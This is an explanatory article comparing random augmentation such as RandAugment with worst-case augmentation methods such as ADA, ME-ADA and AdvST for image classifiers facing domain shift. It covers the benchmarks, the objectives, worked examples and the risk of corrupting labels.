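# Worst-case semantic augmentation and random augmentation for robustness to domain shift

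## Random augmentation, worst-case augmentation and domain shift

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Data augmentation alters those examples during training, for instance by tilting or recolouring them, to make the training set more varied. One reason to augment data is to prepare the classifier for domain shift, where it must handle pictures from a different camera, hospital or visual style than its training pictures, while the task and classes stay the same. Random augmentation chooses the alterations at random, as in RandAugment, a widely used method that Google researchers published in 2019. Worst-case augmentation searches for the alterations that cause the current model's largest errors.

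A small experiment in *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* shows how much domain shift can reduce accuracy. Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-18, a small standard neural network. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They then trained it without augmentation on photographs of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. It correctly classified 98.5% of new photographs, 55.6% of paintings of the same seven subjects, 25.8% of sketches (give or take about five points) and 18.6% of cartoons. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

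People easily recognise scenes in line drawings, often as fast as in photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) points to texture as a large part of the difference between people and classifiers, because classifiers can pick up some aspects of an object's shape but rely heavily on surface texture, and a pencil sketch of a giraffe has almost none.

### Training, domains and labels

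Ordinary training picks the parameters θ of a classifier $f_\theta$ that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its class, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier gives the right class a low probability. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, the baseline in nearly every comparison of augmentation methods. The justification is that if the $n$ examples are independent draws from some distribution, their average loss approximates the expected loss on further draws from that distribution. This argument does not apply to draws from a different distribution.

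Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe distribution shift in terms of attributes. Every picture has a class and some nuisance attributes, such as the hospital where a mammogram was taken. They assume that the process turning attributes into a picture is the same everywhere, and that only the mix of attributes changes between training and testing. For example, a tissue image showing a tumour keeps the same class when another hospital's equipment stains the tissue a different shade.

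In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from subpopulation shift, in which every test group appears in training but in different proportions. Single-domain generalisation is harder because there is only one source domain to learn from. When Wiles and colleagues study unseen attribute values, they require the training set to contain at least two values of the nuisance attribute, so that a model can learn to ignore it. For example, a model trained on images from two hospitals can learn that stain colour varies while the diagnosis does not. A model trained only on photographs has no such comparison from which to learn that fur texture is a matter of style and not part of what makes a dog. Augmentation is one way to supply that knowledge.

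An augmentation is a function τ that replaces the picture x with τ(x) and keeps the label y. Random augmentation fixes a distribution G over such functions before training starts and minimises the average loss under it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x_i)),\,y_i)\big]$$

Worst-case augmentation fixes a set T of permitted changes and trains on whichever member of it currently does the most damage:

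$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\tau\in T}\;\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x_i)),\,y_i)$$

Robustness can also be tested on average or in the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a family of corruptions, in contrast to adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small perturbation an attacker could tailor to the classifier.

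An altered picture can safely keep its label only if it still shows the same class, a requirement called label preservation. Cugu and colleagues count flips, crops and rotations among the usual label-preserving changes, and warn that covering part of a picture, or mixing it with another, can alter its class. Whether rotation preserves the label also depends on the task, since an upside-down dog is still a dog but an upside-down 6 is a 9. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023), which searches for worst-case transformations, stipulates that every transformed picture keeps its original label, but this rule does not ensure that the picture still shows that class.

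The risk is greater for worst-case methods. A picture that no longer shows its class tends to produce a high loss, so a search for high loss will move towards such pictures unless it is constrained. Without a constraint, it could produce a blank square still labelled "dog". Random augmentation also ruins some pictures, but it doesn't select transformations by their loss.

### RandAugment step by step

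RandAugment was designed to save computation. Its predecessor, AutoAugment, used reinforcement learning to search for a good augmentation policy, choosing which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. It ran the search on a small stand-in task, then applied the resulting policy to the real one. In *RandAugment* (2019), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues replaced this search with random selection. By their count, this reduced the number of candidate policies from about $10^{32}$ to about $10^{2}$. For one object-detection task, AutoAugment's search took about 15,000 GPU hours, while RandAugment required trying six settings.

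The algorithm has two settings, N and M. N is the number of operations applied in a row, and M is the strength they all share. Both stay constant throughout a training run.

1. When the training loop reaches a picture, draw one of 14 operations, each with probability 1/14.
2. Repeat the draw until there are N operations. The same one may come up twice.
3. Apply them in the order drawn, each at strength M.
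4. Train on the result with the original label, and draw afresh the next time the picture comes round.

Five of the 14 operations change the image's geometry: rotate, shear-x and shear-y (which slant it horizontally or vertically), translate-x and translate-y. Seven change colour or tone: color (saturation), contrast, brightness, autoContrast (which stretches the tones to the full range), equalize (which evens out how often each tone occurs), posterize (which reduces the number of distinct tones) and solarize (which inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold). Sharpness acts on edges, and identity leaves the image unchanged. M ranges from 0 to 10, where 10 is the maximum that the designers set for each operation, although Cubuk and colleagues also tried values up to 30.

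With N = 2 and M = 9, the draws for a photograph of a brown dog under a pale sky might be rotate and then solarize. If the maximum rotation is 30 degrees, a strength of 9 rotates the picture by 27 degrees. Solarize then inverts the bright areas, so the sky goes dark while most of the dog keeps its colour. The network trains on this image with the label "dog". On the next pass, the draws might be identity and translate-x, which only move the dog slightly off centre. The algorithm never compares the losses on the two versions.

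With 14 operations and N = 2, there are 14 × 14 = 196 ordered sequences at each magnitude. Some give the same result (such as rotate then identity and identity then rotate), and one, identity twice, leaves the image unchanged. At least one operation is geometric in 115 of the 196 sequences, or 59%.

Cubuk and colleagues set N and M by trying a small grid of values and keeping the best. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in the sketch experiment, they tried N from 1 to 3 and six magnitudes on ImageNet, applying the augmentation after the usual random flips and crops. N = 2 and M = 9 worked best. Larger networks did better with stronger distortion; the best magnitude for EfficientNet-B5, for example, was 17. Stronger distortion also worked better with larger training sets, which surprised the team because small datasets are usually said to need more regularisation.

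Cubuk and colleagues also measured what each operation contributes by adding it to random subsets of the others on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Rotation helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and each of the shears added 0.9. Most of the colour operations made almost no difference, and posterize lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. But they measured this on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. Colour operations might well help more when the target domain is cartoons, and the effect on robustness was left as an open question.

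RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations to a picture, which is different from adding random noise, though its name can lead people to confuse the two. With N = 2, it makes two draws, and each one moves or recolours the whole picture in a coherent way. A person could describe the result as tilted, darker or half negative, so most of RandAugment's operations are semantic transformations in the sense that people have words for the changes. Adding Gaussian noise means drawing a separate random number for every pixel and colour channel, or 150,528 independent draws for a picture of a common size, 224 by 224 pixels. The result is the same scene with a grainy surface. An experiment that compares "semantic" with "random" augmentation is therefore mislabelled if it uses RandAugment as the random method, and results for Gaussian noise can't be assumed to hold for RandAugment.

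### Three questions about any augmentation

Augmentation methods differ in the space in which they make changes, how they choose those changes, and what outside data or knowledge they use. The space may be the individual pixels, a set of hand-written transformations, or the internal space of a generative model, a network that produces images. Methods may choose changes at random or look for ones that produce high loss. The outside information ranges from a single noise level to a web-sized collection of captioned images.

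| Method | Space of the change | Rule of choice | What comes in from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Pixels | Random | A noise level |
| RandAugment | Hand-written transformations | Random | Human judgement about which operations leave the class intact |
| Pixel-level worst-case search | Pixels | High loss | A limit on how far a picture may move |
| Worst-case transformation search | Hand-written transformations | High loss | The same human judgement as in RandAugment, plus a limit |
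| Text-to-image generation | A generator's space | Random or high loss, within a text prompt | The generator's training images and captions, plus the prompt |

Moving from Gaussian noise to RandAugment changes the space but not the rule of choice. Moving from RandAugment to a worst-case search over similar transformations changes the rule of choice, at least in principle. In practice, the two rules can be combined. AdvST, the method of Zheng and colleagues, draws the types of operation at random and then adjusts their settings to raise the loss. Moving from RandAugment to a text-to-image generator that searches for hard cases changes all three answers at once, so if accuracy rises, any of the three changes could be the cause.

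Some methods combine distortions and selection rules in less familiar ways. DeepAugment, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, passes an image through an image-to-image network while randomly scrambling the network's weights and signals. The resulting distortions look elaborate, but the method does not select them for difficulty. It also works with untrained networks, so it does not need to draw on outside images. Cugu and colleagues choose at random, as RandAugment does, but from a different set of 22 corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. AutoAugment fits neither rule in the table, because it selects policies that lead to high accuracy on held-out images and does not seek out the images with the highest loss.

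The easiest question to overlook is what information an augmentation brings in from outside the source domain. Wiles and colleagues treat every augmentation as an approximation of the real process that generates images from attributes. RandAugment approximates it with hand-written rules. A learned method may instead train a network on slides from several hospitals to redraw one slide in the style of another, which requires images from more than one domain. On this view, the benefit depends on how good the approximation is. A generator trained on thousands of sketches can imitate sketching very well, but then the sketch domain is no longer strictly unseen. Generators trained only on the source domain have the opposite problem, because their output stays close to the source style, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

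### Kinds of shift and the test sets for them

Domain shifts come in different kinds. Corruptions such as noise, fog, blur and heavy compression degrade an image but leave its content unchanged. Style shifts replace a photograph with another kind of depiction, such as a woodcut or a toy. Changes of place or equipment produce ordinary images from a different source, such as another hospital's microscope or a street in another country. RandAugment's operations cover these shifts unevenly. They include brightness and contrast changes, which are also standard test corruptions, but none of them turns a photograph into a line drawing or gives a shop French architecture.

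Researchers disagree about how far robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic changes may not transfer to shifts in real use, and cite a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently did harm on satellite images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that performance on artificial blur did track performance on real blur. These findings are compatible, because artificial blur closely imitates real blur but should not be expected to imitate a move from one continent to another.

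These are the test sets that recur in the literature:

- Digits combines five collections of numerals. Zheng and colleagues train on the handwritten digits of MNIST and test on the other four, MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN and USPS.
- PACS holds 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the seven subjects above. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built it because earlier benchmarks, which mostly varied the camera or the way people had collected the photographs, had become too easy.
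- DomainNet is the large version of the same idea, with 345 classes and about 596,000 images in six domains: real pictures, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.
- OfficeHome covers 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists as art, clip art, product images without a background, and ordinary photographs.
- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation pictures. They ask researchers not to train on those corruptions.
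- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from embroidery to video games. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 errs on 7.9% of ordinary pictures of those classes and on 63.9% of the renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketch-like images and matches ImageNet's validation set in classes and size.
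- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that fooled a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers.
- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of photographs whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could.
- WILDS gathers ten datasets with shifts from real applications. They include photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and tissue slides from five hospitals, and a few of the ten hold text, molecules or computer code instead of pictures.

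The usual PACS protocol trains on three of the four domains and tests on the fourth. The single-domain version trains on one and tests on the other three, which is much harder, and scores from the two protocols are not comparable.

ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 fit none of the three kinds of shift very well. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe how they built ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 photographs and removed those that their classifiers got right or nearly right, which left 8,925. Limiting repeated types of error reduced these to 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished set correctly. ImageNet-A is therefore a worst-case selection of test images, chosen using the errors of one network design, though other designs also do badly on them. Its companion set,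 ImageNet-O, contains outliers, which belong to none of the known classes, and tests whether a model can detect them.

It is unclear whether ImageNetV2 involves any domain shift, so a method that gains nothing on it has not necessarily failed at domain shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced the dataset and reported that classifiers rank almost exactly the same on its images as on the original ones. Accuracy falls by 11 to 14 points, but a later reanalysis attributed most of this to statistical bias in how the dataset was built and put the corrected drop at 3.6 points. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists ImageNetV2's 10,000 images among its in-distribution tests.

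Several of these sets have also become much easier for models trained on the open web. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of 98.6% on PACS for a linear classifier on top of features from CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images. The classifier was trained on several pooled domains, not on photographs alone, so its score is not directly comparable with the 25.8% on sketches, but it leaves such a model very little room to improve on PACS. Corruption tests have become easier for these models too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain pictures with the noise, blur and compression of ImageNet-C. They had to invent stranger distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, to get a test that still separates good models from better ones.

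This apparent robustness may only reflect the presence of target-domain images in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by extracting 57 million clearly natural images from a web collection of about 200 million and training CLIP on those alone. The model did markedly worse on drawings and other renditions, of which the full collection held at least 16 million. The paper also found that in ImageNet-R and in four of DomainNet's six domains, at least 5% of the images are of the opposite type, either natural images among renditions or renditions among natural images.

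An older ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs is in some ways better for judging augmentation than a modern model trained on web data. ImageNet's collectors asked for photographs only. Some renditions got in anyway, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues could confidently identify only 0.4% of the images as renditions. If such a network classifies sketches better after augmentation, the augmentation is a plausible cause. A CLIP-based classifier, by contrast, may score well on the same sketches largely because its training data included sketches.

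## Searching image transformations for the worst case

A worst-case method needs a rule for which changes it may make to an image. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) took this rule from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well under the worst distribution in a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set. Most later methods of this kind build on their algorithm, adversarial data augmentation (ADA).

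### Adversarial data augmentation

ADA's uncertainty set contains every distribution P within a distance ρ of the source distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here sup means the largest value any permitted P can reach. $D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of moving the source pictures until they form the other distribution. Moving one picture x to x′ costs

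$$c_\theta(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g_\theta(x)-g_\theta(x')\rVert^2$$

where $g_\theta(x)$ is the picture's features, the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes from it. Changing the label costs infinity. Measuring distance in features should leave room for a change of domain. Colouring in a grey digit alters nearly every pixel, but the features may hardly move if they mostly record the strokes.

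Nobody can search all possible distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replaced the limit ρ with a penalty of strength γ. A duality result then splits the problem into one search per picture. For a source picture $x_0$ with label $y_0$, the search looks for

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \;\big\{\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y_0) - \gamma\, c_\theta(x,x_0)\big\}$$

A large γ keeps the result near the original. Training alternates between making hard pictures and learning from them:

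1. Train the network for a while on the current dataset.
2. Draw pictures from that dataset. For each one, hold the network fixed and alter the pixels by gradient ascent, which means working out how each pixel affects the score and nudging all of them in the direction that raises it.
3. Add the results to the dataset under the labels of the pictures they came from.
4. Repeat for K rounds, then finish training on the enlarged dataset.

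In the digit experiments, each round had 100 training steps, and each altered picture took 15 ascent steps. Later rounds can start from pictures that earlier rounds altered, so changes can accumulate.

Volpi and colleagues also worked out roughly how far a picture moves. When γ is large, its features shift by about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\nabla_z \ell = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_j p_j w_j - w_{y_0}\Big)$$

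where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives class j and $w_j$ is that class's weight vector in the final layer. If the model is already almost certain of the right class, the bracket is close to zero and the picture barely moves. The shift grows as the model gives the right class less probability, so pictures that it confidently gets wrong tend to move most.

The right γ depends on how far away the target domain is, which is unknown in single-domain generalisation. They therefore trained seven networks with γ ranging from 1 down to one millionth and, for each test picture, used the answer of the most confident network. The formula above may not hold for such small values, so it is a better guide to direction than to distance. Preparing for distant domains also lowered accuracy on USPS, a set of digits very similar to the MNIST training digits, a drop they attributed to the search skipping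 over nearby domains.

### Why pixel search stays close to the source

With a single round and a strong penalty, ADA, which measures distance in features, did better on unseen digit sets than the same procedure with distance measured in pixels. Zheng and colleagues, whose AdvST appears below, later passed 1,000 generated digits through a network trained on MNIST and plotted the features in two dimensions. Most of ADA's pictures still lay close to the MNIST digits and covered little of the four target domains.

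A flattened plot like that depends on the network and the projection. Volpi and Murino (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, where they searched for the colour and contrast changes that most reduced the accuracy of MNIST classifiers. An ordinarily trained network fell from 99.3% accuracy to 12.2%. A network trained with ADA fell to 17.7%, so training on hard pixel changes had given it very little protection against recolouring.

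Besides the penalty, another cause is that a pixel search has easier ways to raise the loss than giving the image a new style. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values that can change independently, and thousands of tiny, uncoordinated changes can fool a network while a person sees the same digit with some speckle. Gradient ascent follows the steepest increase from its starting point, and nothing in the score favours a change that is consistent across the picture, such as a coloured background.

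Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, blame the feature penalty and try to offset it. Their method, M-ADA, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on the source domain. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so M-ADA adds its rebuilding error to the score:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x^+),\,y) \;-\; \alpha\, c_\theta(x,x^+) \;+\; \beta\,\lVert x^+ - V(x^+)\rVert^2$$

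V is the autoencoder and $x^+$ is the altered picture. The last term pushes the picture away from the source in pixel space, while the middle term pulls it back in feature space. But an autoencoder also rebuilds meaningless pictures badly, so the new term can't separate them from pictures in an unfamiliar style.

M-ADA also changes the training. It trains a single network instead of ADA's group of networks. In each round, it takes a trial step on the source domain, measures the loss after that step on every synthetic domain made so far, and then updates the network using the source and synthetic losses together. An improvement over ADA could therefore come from the synthetic images or from the training scheme.

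ME-ADA keeps ADA's pixel search and adds the entropy of the model's prediction to the score:

$$h_\theta(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Suppose the model gives the right class a probability of 0.1 on each of two altered digits. On the first, it gives a single wrong class the other 0.9, and on the second, it gives all ten classes 0.1 each. The loss is 2.30 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.33 for the first and 2.30 for the second. ME-ADA therefore favors the second digit, which leaves the model unsure, over the first, which makes it confidently wrong. Plain ADA ranks the two equally. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* that the entropy term takes one line of code.

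Their justification comes from information theory. A model that generalises well should discard details of a picture that are irrelevant to its class, so the most useful hard pictures are those the model can't yet compress in this way. Zhao and colleagues can't directly compute how much detail the model keeps, but they show that it is at least as large as the entropy of the model's predictions across the whole dataset. The step from this bound to the formula above is loose, because ME-ADA raises the entropy on single pictures instead. A model that confidently assigns a tenth of the pictures to each digit has the highest possible entropy across the dataset and none on any single picture. Raising the entropy on single pictures may still be a good heuristic, but the derivation supports it less than it seems to.

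### AdvST step by step

AdvST changes the space of the search. It leaves the individual pixels alone and adjusts the settings of 12 standard image operations:

| Operation | Settings the search can adjust |
|---|---|
| HSV (hue, saturation and brightness) | 3 |
| Shear, translate | 2 each |
| Rotate, scale, contrast, sharpness, invert, solarize | 1 each |
| Equalize, posterize, cutout (which covers part of the picture) | None |

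In AdvST, Zheng and colleagues chain up to three different operations into what they call a semantics transformation. The chain with the most settings combines HSV, shear and translate. It has seven settings, compared with 150,528 for a pixel search on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each AdvST setting changes the whole picture coherently, so the search has to turn, stretch or recolour the picture and can't produce speckle.

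The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x;\omega)),\,y) - \lambda\, d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega),\,x)\big]$$

where τ is a chain of operations, ω its settings, ψ the settings of all the chains together, G the random rule for drawing chains, and $d_\theta$ the squared distance between the features of the two pictures. The maximum covers only the settings, and chance decides which operations a picture gets. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, goes as follows:

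1. Train the network on batches from a pool of pictures, which at first holds only the source domain.
2. For each source picture, choose a chain length of one, two or three with equal probability, then draw a chain of that length.
3. Give the chain starting settings, and improve them by gradient ascent with the network held fixed.
4. Save the final picture under the original label. Together these pictures form a new synthetic domain, which joins the pool.

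The update in the third step is

$$\omega^{t} = \omega^{t-1} + \beta\,\nabla_\omega\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x;\omega^{t-1})),\,y) - \lambda\, d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega^{t-1}),\,x)\big]$$

where β is the step size. Computing the gradient requires operations whose output changes smoothly with their settings, and Zheng and colleagues use a software library that provides them. Posterize has no usable gradient, so AdvST gives it a random strength and treats it as if it left the picture unchanged when working out the gradients of the other operations. A variant, AdvST-ME, adds ME-ADA's entropy term to the score.

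As an example with invented numbers, a picture of a brown giraffe under a blue sky goes through three steps. The chain adjusts brightness and then hue. Hue is a position on a colour wheel, so its setting is a fraction of a full turn. The step size is 0.1 and λ is 10. For the unchanged picture, the model gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.90. If the gradient is 1.0 for hue and −0.5 for brightness, the first step turns the hue by 0.1, or 36 degrees, and lowers the brightness by 0.05. The next step starts from the new picture and uses a gradient recomputed there.

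| Step | Hue turn | Brightness | Probability of "giraffe" | Loss | Feature penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 36° | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 65° | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 120° | −0.17 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 1.38 | 0.74 |

By the third step, the giraffe is green, the sky is pink and the scene is a little darker. A person would still recognize the giraffe, but the model mostly no longer classifies it as one, so this is a good training picture. The penalty has grown from zero to about two thirds of the loss. Because it rises with the square of the feature distance, another step eventually adds more to the penalty than to the loss, and the search settles.

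The pool holds only the synthetic domains from the last K searches, with K between 2 and 5, because keeping every domain would soon exceed the computer's memory. Training on several domains at once helps the network retain what it learned from older distortions while it learns the newest. The training loss also includes two terms that are not used to make the pictures. One makes the features of pictures with the same label more similar, and the other discourages overconfident predictions.

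The search accounts for most of the computation. One ascent step takes about as much computation as one training step, because both backpropagate through the whole network. With up to $T_{\max}$ ascent steps per image, an epoch takes up to $1 + T_{\max}$ times as much computation as ordinary training. $T_{\max}$ was 20 for digits and 50 for PACS and DomainNet, giving factors of up to 21 and 51. The actual factors are lower because the search stops once a step changes the loss by less than 0.1.

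*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for AdvST and two pixel searches, ADA and ME-ADA. Averaged over the four possible source domains of PACS, training took 1.90 hours with AdvST, 2.13 with ADA and 2.10 with ME-ADA. On OfficeHome, it took 0.75, 1.95 and 1.90 hours, respectively. AdvST was no slower than the pixel searches on either dataset, but these timings don't include random augmentation, which needs no search.

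Zhang and colleagues propose an extension of AdvST that leaves its search alone and changes how the network learns from the results. Their optimiser, LEAwareSGD, tracks the Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaotic systems. Here it describes what happens to a tiny disturbance δθ of the network's parameters as training goes on:

$$\mathrm{LE} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\delta\theta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta\theta_0\rVert}$$

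The disturbance grows if the exponent is positive and dies away if it is negative. Zhang and colleagues aim for slightly below zero, where they expect training to be stable but still able to explore. When the exponent rises by ΔLE, the optimiser multiplies the learning rate by exp(−β ΔLE), where β is now a sensitivity setting. With their setting of 0.1, a rise of 0.5 would cut the learning rate by about 5%. If the exponent falls, the learning rate does not change. The method also adds weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, to push the exponent below zero. With the rule for making pictures unchanged, the optimiser raised AdvST's average accuracy on PACS by 2.4 points, so how a network trains on hard pictures can matter as well as how hard they are.

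### Searching part of the way

Other methods divide the work between chance and search differently.

Volpi and Murino search over sequences of image operations without using gradients. They pair each operation with a fixed list of strengths, such as 20 levels of brightness or 30 of extra red, which gives 211 options and about 9.4 million (211³) sequences of three. To score a sequence, they apply it to 1,000 pictures and measure the model's accuracy. Because the same sequence is applied to every picture, the search finds general weaknesses of the model rather than ones specific to a single picture. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it also works on a model whose internals are hidden.

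Random search draws sequences of transformations at random and keeps the most damaging one. Evolutionary search starts with ten sequences, favours the more damaging ones as parents, splices pairs together and occasionally swaps in a new operation. On MNIST, evolutionary search needed about 310 evaluations to find sequences more damaging than 99.9% of random draws. Many random sequences did the model little harm, so random augmentation spends much of its time on changes the model can already handle. This is the basic reason to search for damaging sequences.

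Training starts with a list that holds only "no change". In the digit experiments, a search after every 10,000 training steps finds the sequence of transformations that hurts the current model most and adds it to the list. Training draws from this list at random. After 100 rounds, the list holds 100 sequences that were each hard for the model at some point. The control networks train on sequences drawn at random from the full set of 9.4 million. Both methods use the same operations and strengths, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of how the sequences are chosen.

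A network with ordinary training scored 12.2% on the worst sequences that a new evolutionary search could find. Training on random sequences raised the score to 92.7%, and training on sequences from evolutionary search raised it to 97.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the right kind of transformation, and choosing difficult sequences added five points. However, the test used the same operations as the training, so it doesn't measure how well either network trained on transformed images would perform in a new domain.

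In *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider most image operations unsuitable for gradient ascent, with geometric ones the main exception. So they draw colour changes at random, as RandAugment does, and train a small second network to choose the geometric changes. For each image, this network outputs six numbers that describe a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing. The classifier is trained to give the same prediction before and after the change, while the second network is trained to make the two predictions differ. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient passed to the second network, so both can learn in the same backward pass. This avoids the repeated ascent steps of ADA and AdvST.

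AugMax searches for even less. It builds on AugMix, a random method that sends a picture through three parallel chains of one to three random operations, averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keep the random operations and strengths but choose the weights to raise the loss:

$$m^\star, w^\star = \arg\max_{m,\,w}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(g(x;\,m,w)),\,y\big), \qquad m\in[0,1],\;\; w_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

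Here g is the mixing procedure, w holds the weights of the three chains, and m sets the blend with the original. AugMax adjusts these four numbers in five ascent steps on ImageNet and ten on smaller datasets. The search changes only how the randomly sampled chains are mixed, so if all three are mild, the hardest mixture will be mild too. AugMax takes much less time to train than conventional adversarial training on pixels. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, an epoch took 2,669 seconds with standard augmentation, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with conventional adversarial training.

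| Method | Left to chance | Chosen to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| ADA, ME-ADA, M-ADA | Which pictures to alter, in ADA | Every pixel |
| AdvST | Operations and their order | Most of their settings |
| Volpi and Murino | Which sequence from the list a picture gets | The sequences on the list |
| Xiao and colleagues | Colour operations | Geometry |
| AugMax | Operations and strengths | Mixing weights |

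### Keeping the label while raising the loss

A search for high loss tends to select images that no longer show their labelled class, and a better model can make this problem worse. Suppose the search turns a 6 upside down. A poor classifier might still predict "6", which gives a low loss. A good classifier predicts "9", as a person would, so the loss under the label "6" is high. The search then favours the rotation because the model classified the image correctly, and training on it teaches the model to label a 9 as a 6.

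ADA and the theory of Zheng and colleagues both assign an infinite penalty to changing the label. The penalty never applies, and so gives no protection, because both algorithms copy each image's label to its transformed version.

The feature penalty depends on how well the model's features capture meaning. Volpi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that distances between the features of large networks usually follow differences in meaning. But the features here come from the model being trained, so the penalty inherits that model's faults. If the model recognises giraffes by the texture of their coats, a clean line drawing of a giraffe is far from the original image in feature space. The penalty then discourages the drawing, even though the model needs to learn from it. A picture that keeps the coat's texture but scrambles the animal's shape may receive only a small penalty.

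The loss and the penalty also depend on the same features. The final layer computes the class probabilities from these features alone, so a green giraffe and an unrecognisable smudge with identical features would have the same loss, penalty and score. The penalty limits how hard a picture can become for the model, but it doesn't independently check what the picture shows.

Volpi and Murino state that their search doesn't enforce label preservation. They rely instead on limiting it to sequences of three or five colour and tone operations, though this isn't always enough. They ran the search on a widely used face detector that found 87.8% of faces in unaltered photographs. Evolutionary search reduced this to 70.5% with sequences of three operations and 17.4% with sequences of five. The detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had faded or disappeared, so some of those pictures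 may no longer have shown a usable face.

Evidence on how much damage this does in training is mixed. As a control for AugMax, Wang and colleagues used the search to choose both the strengths of the operations and the mixing weights. Accuracy on uncorrupted test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 56.6%, against 78.0% for standard training. The drop could have come from images changed so much that their labels no longer applied, or from images that were too hard for the network to fit. Xiao and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they gave the adversarial part too much weight, and suspected that extreme geometric distortions were the cause.

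AdvST also searches over strengths but shows no such harm. Its accuracy on new pictures from the source domain was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 99.7% against 98.5% on the PACS photographs. That accuracy would probably have fallen if the search had ruined a large share of the pictures. The feature penalty may not be the reason, though. When Zheng and colleagues varied its strength λ, average accuracy on the target domains changed by less than two points on both Digits and PACS. The short list of operations probably does more to keep the labels correct. It also helps that AdvST starts every search from an original picture. ADA can start from one it has already altered and measure the penalty from that altered version, so a digit that lost its shape in one round can drift further in the next.

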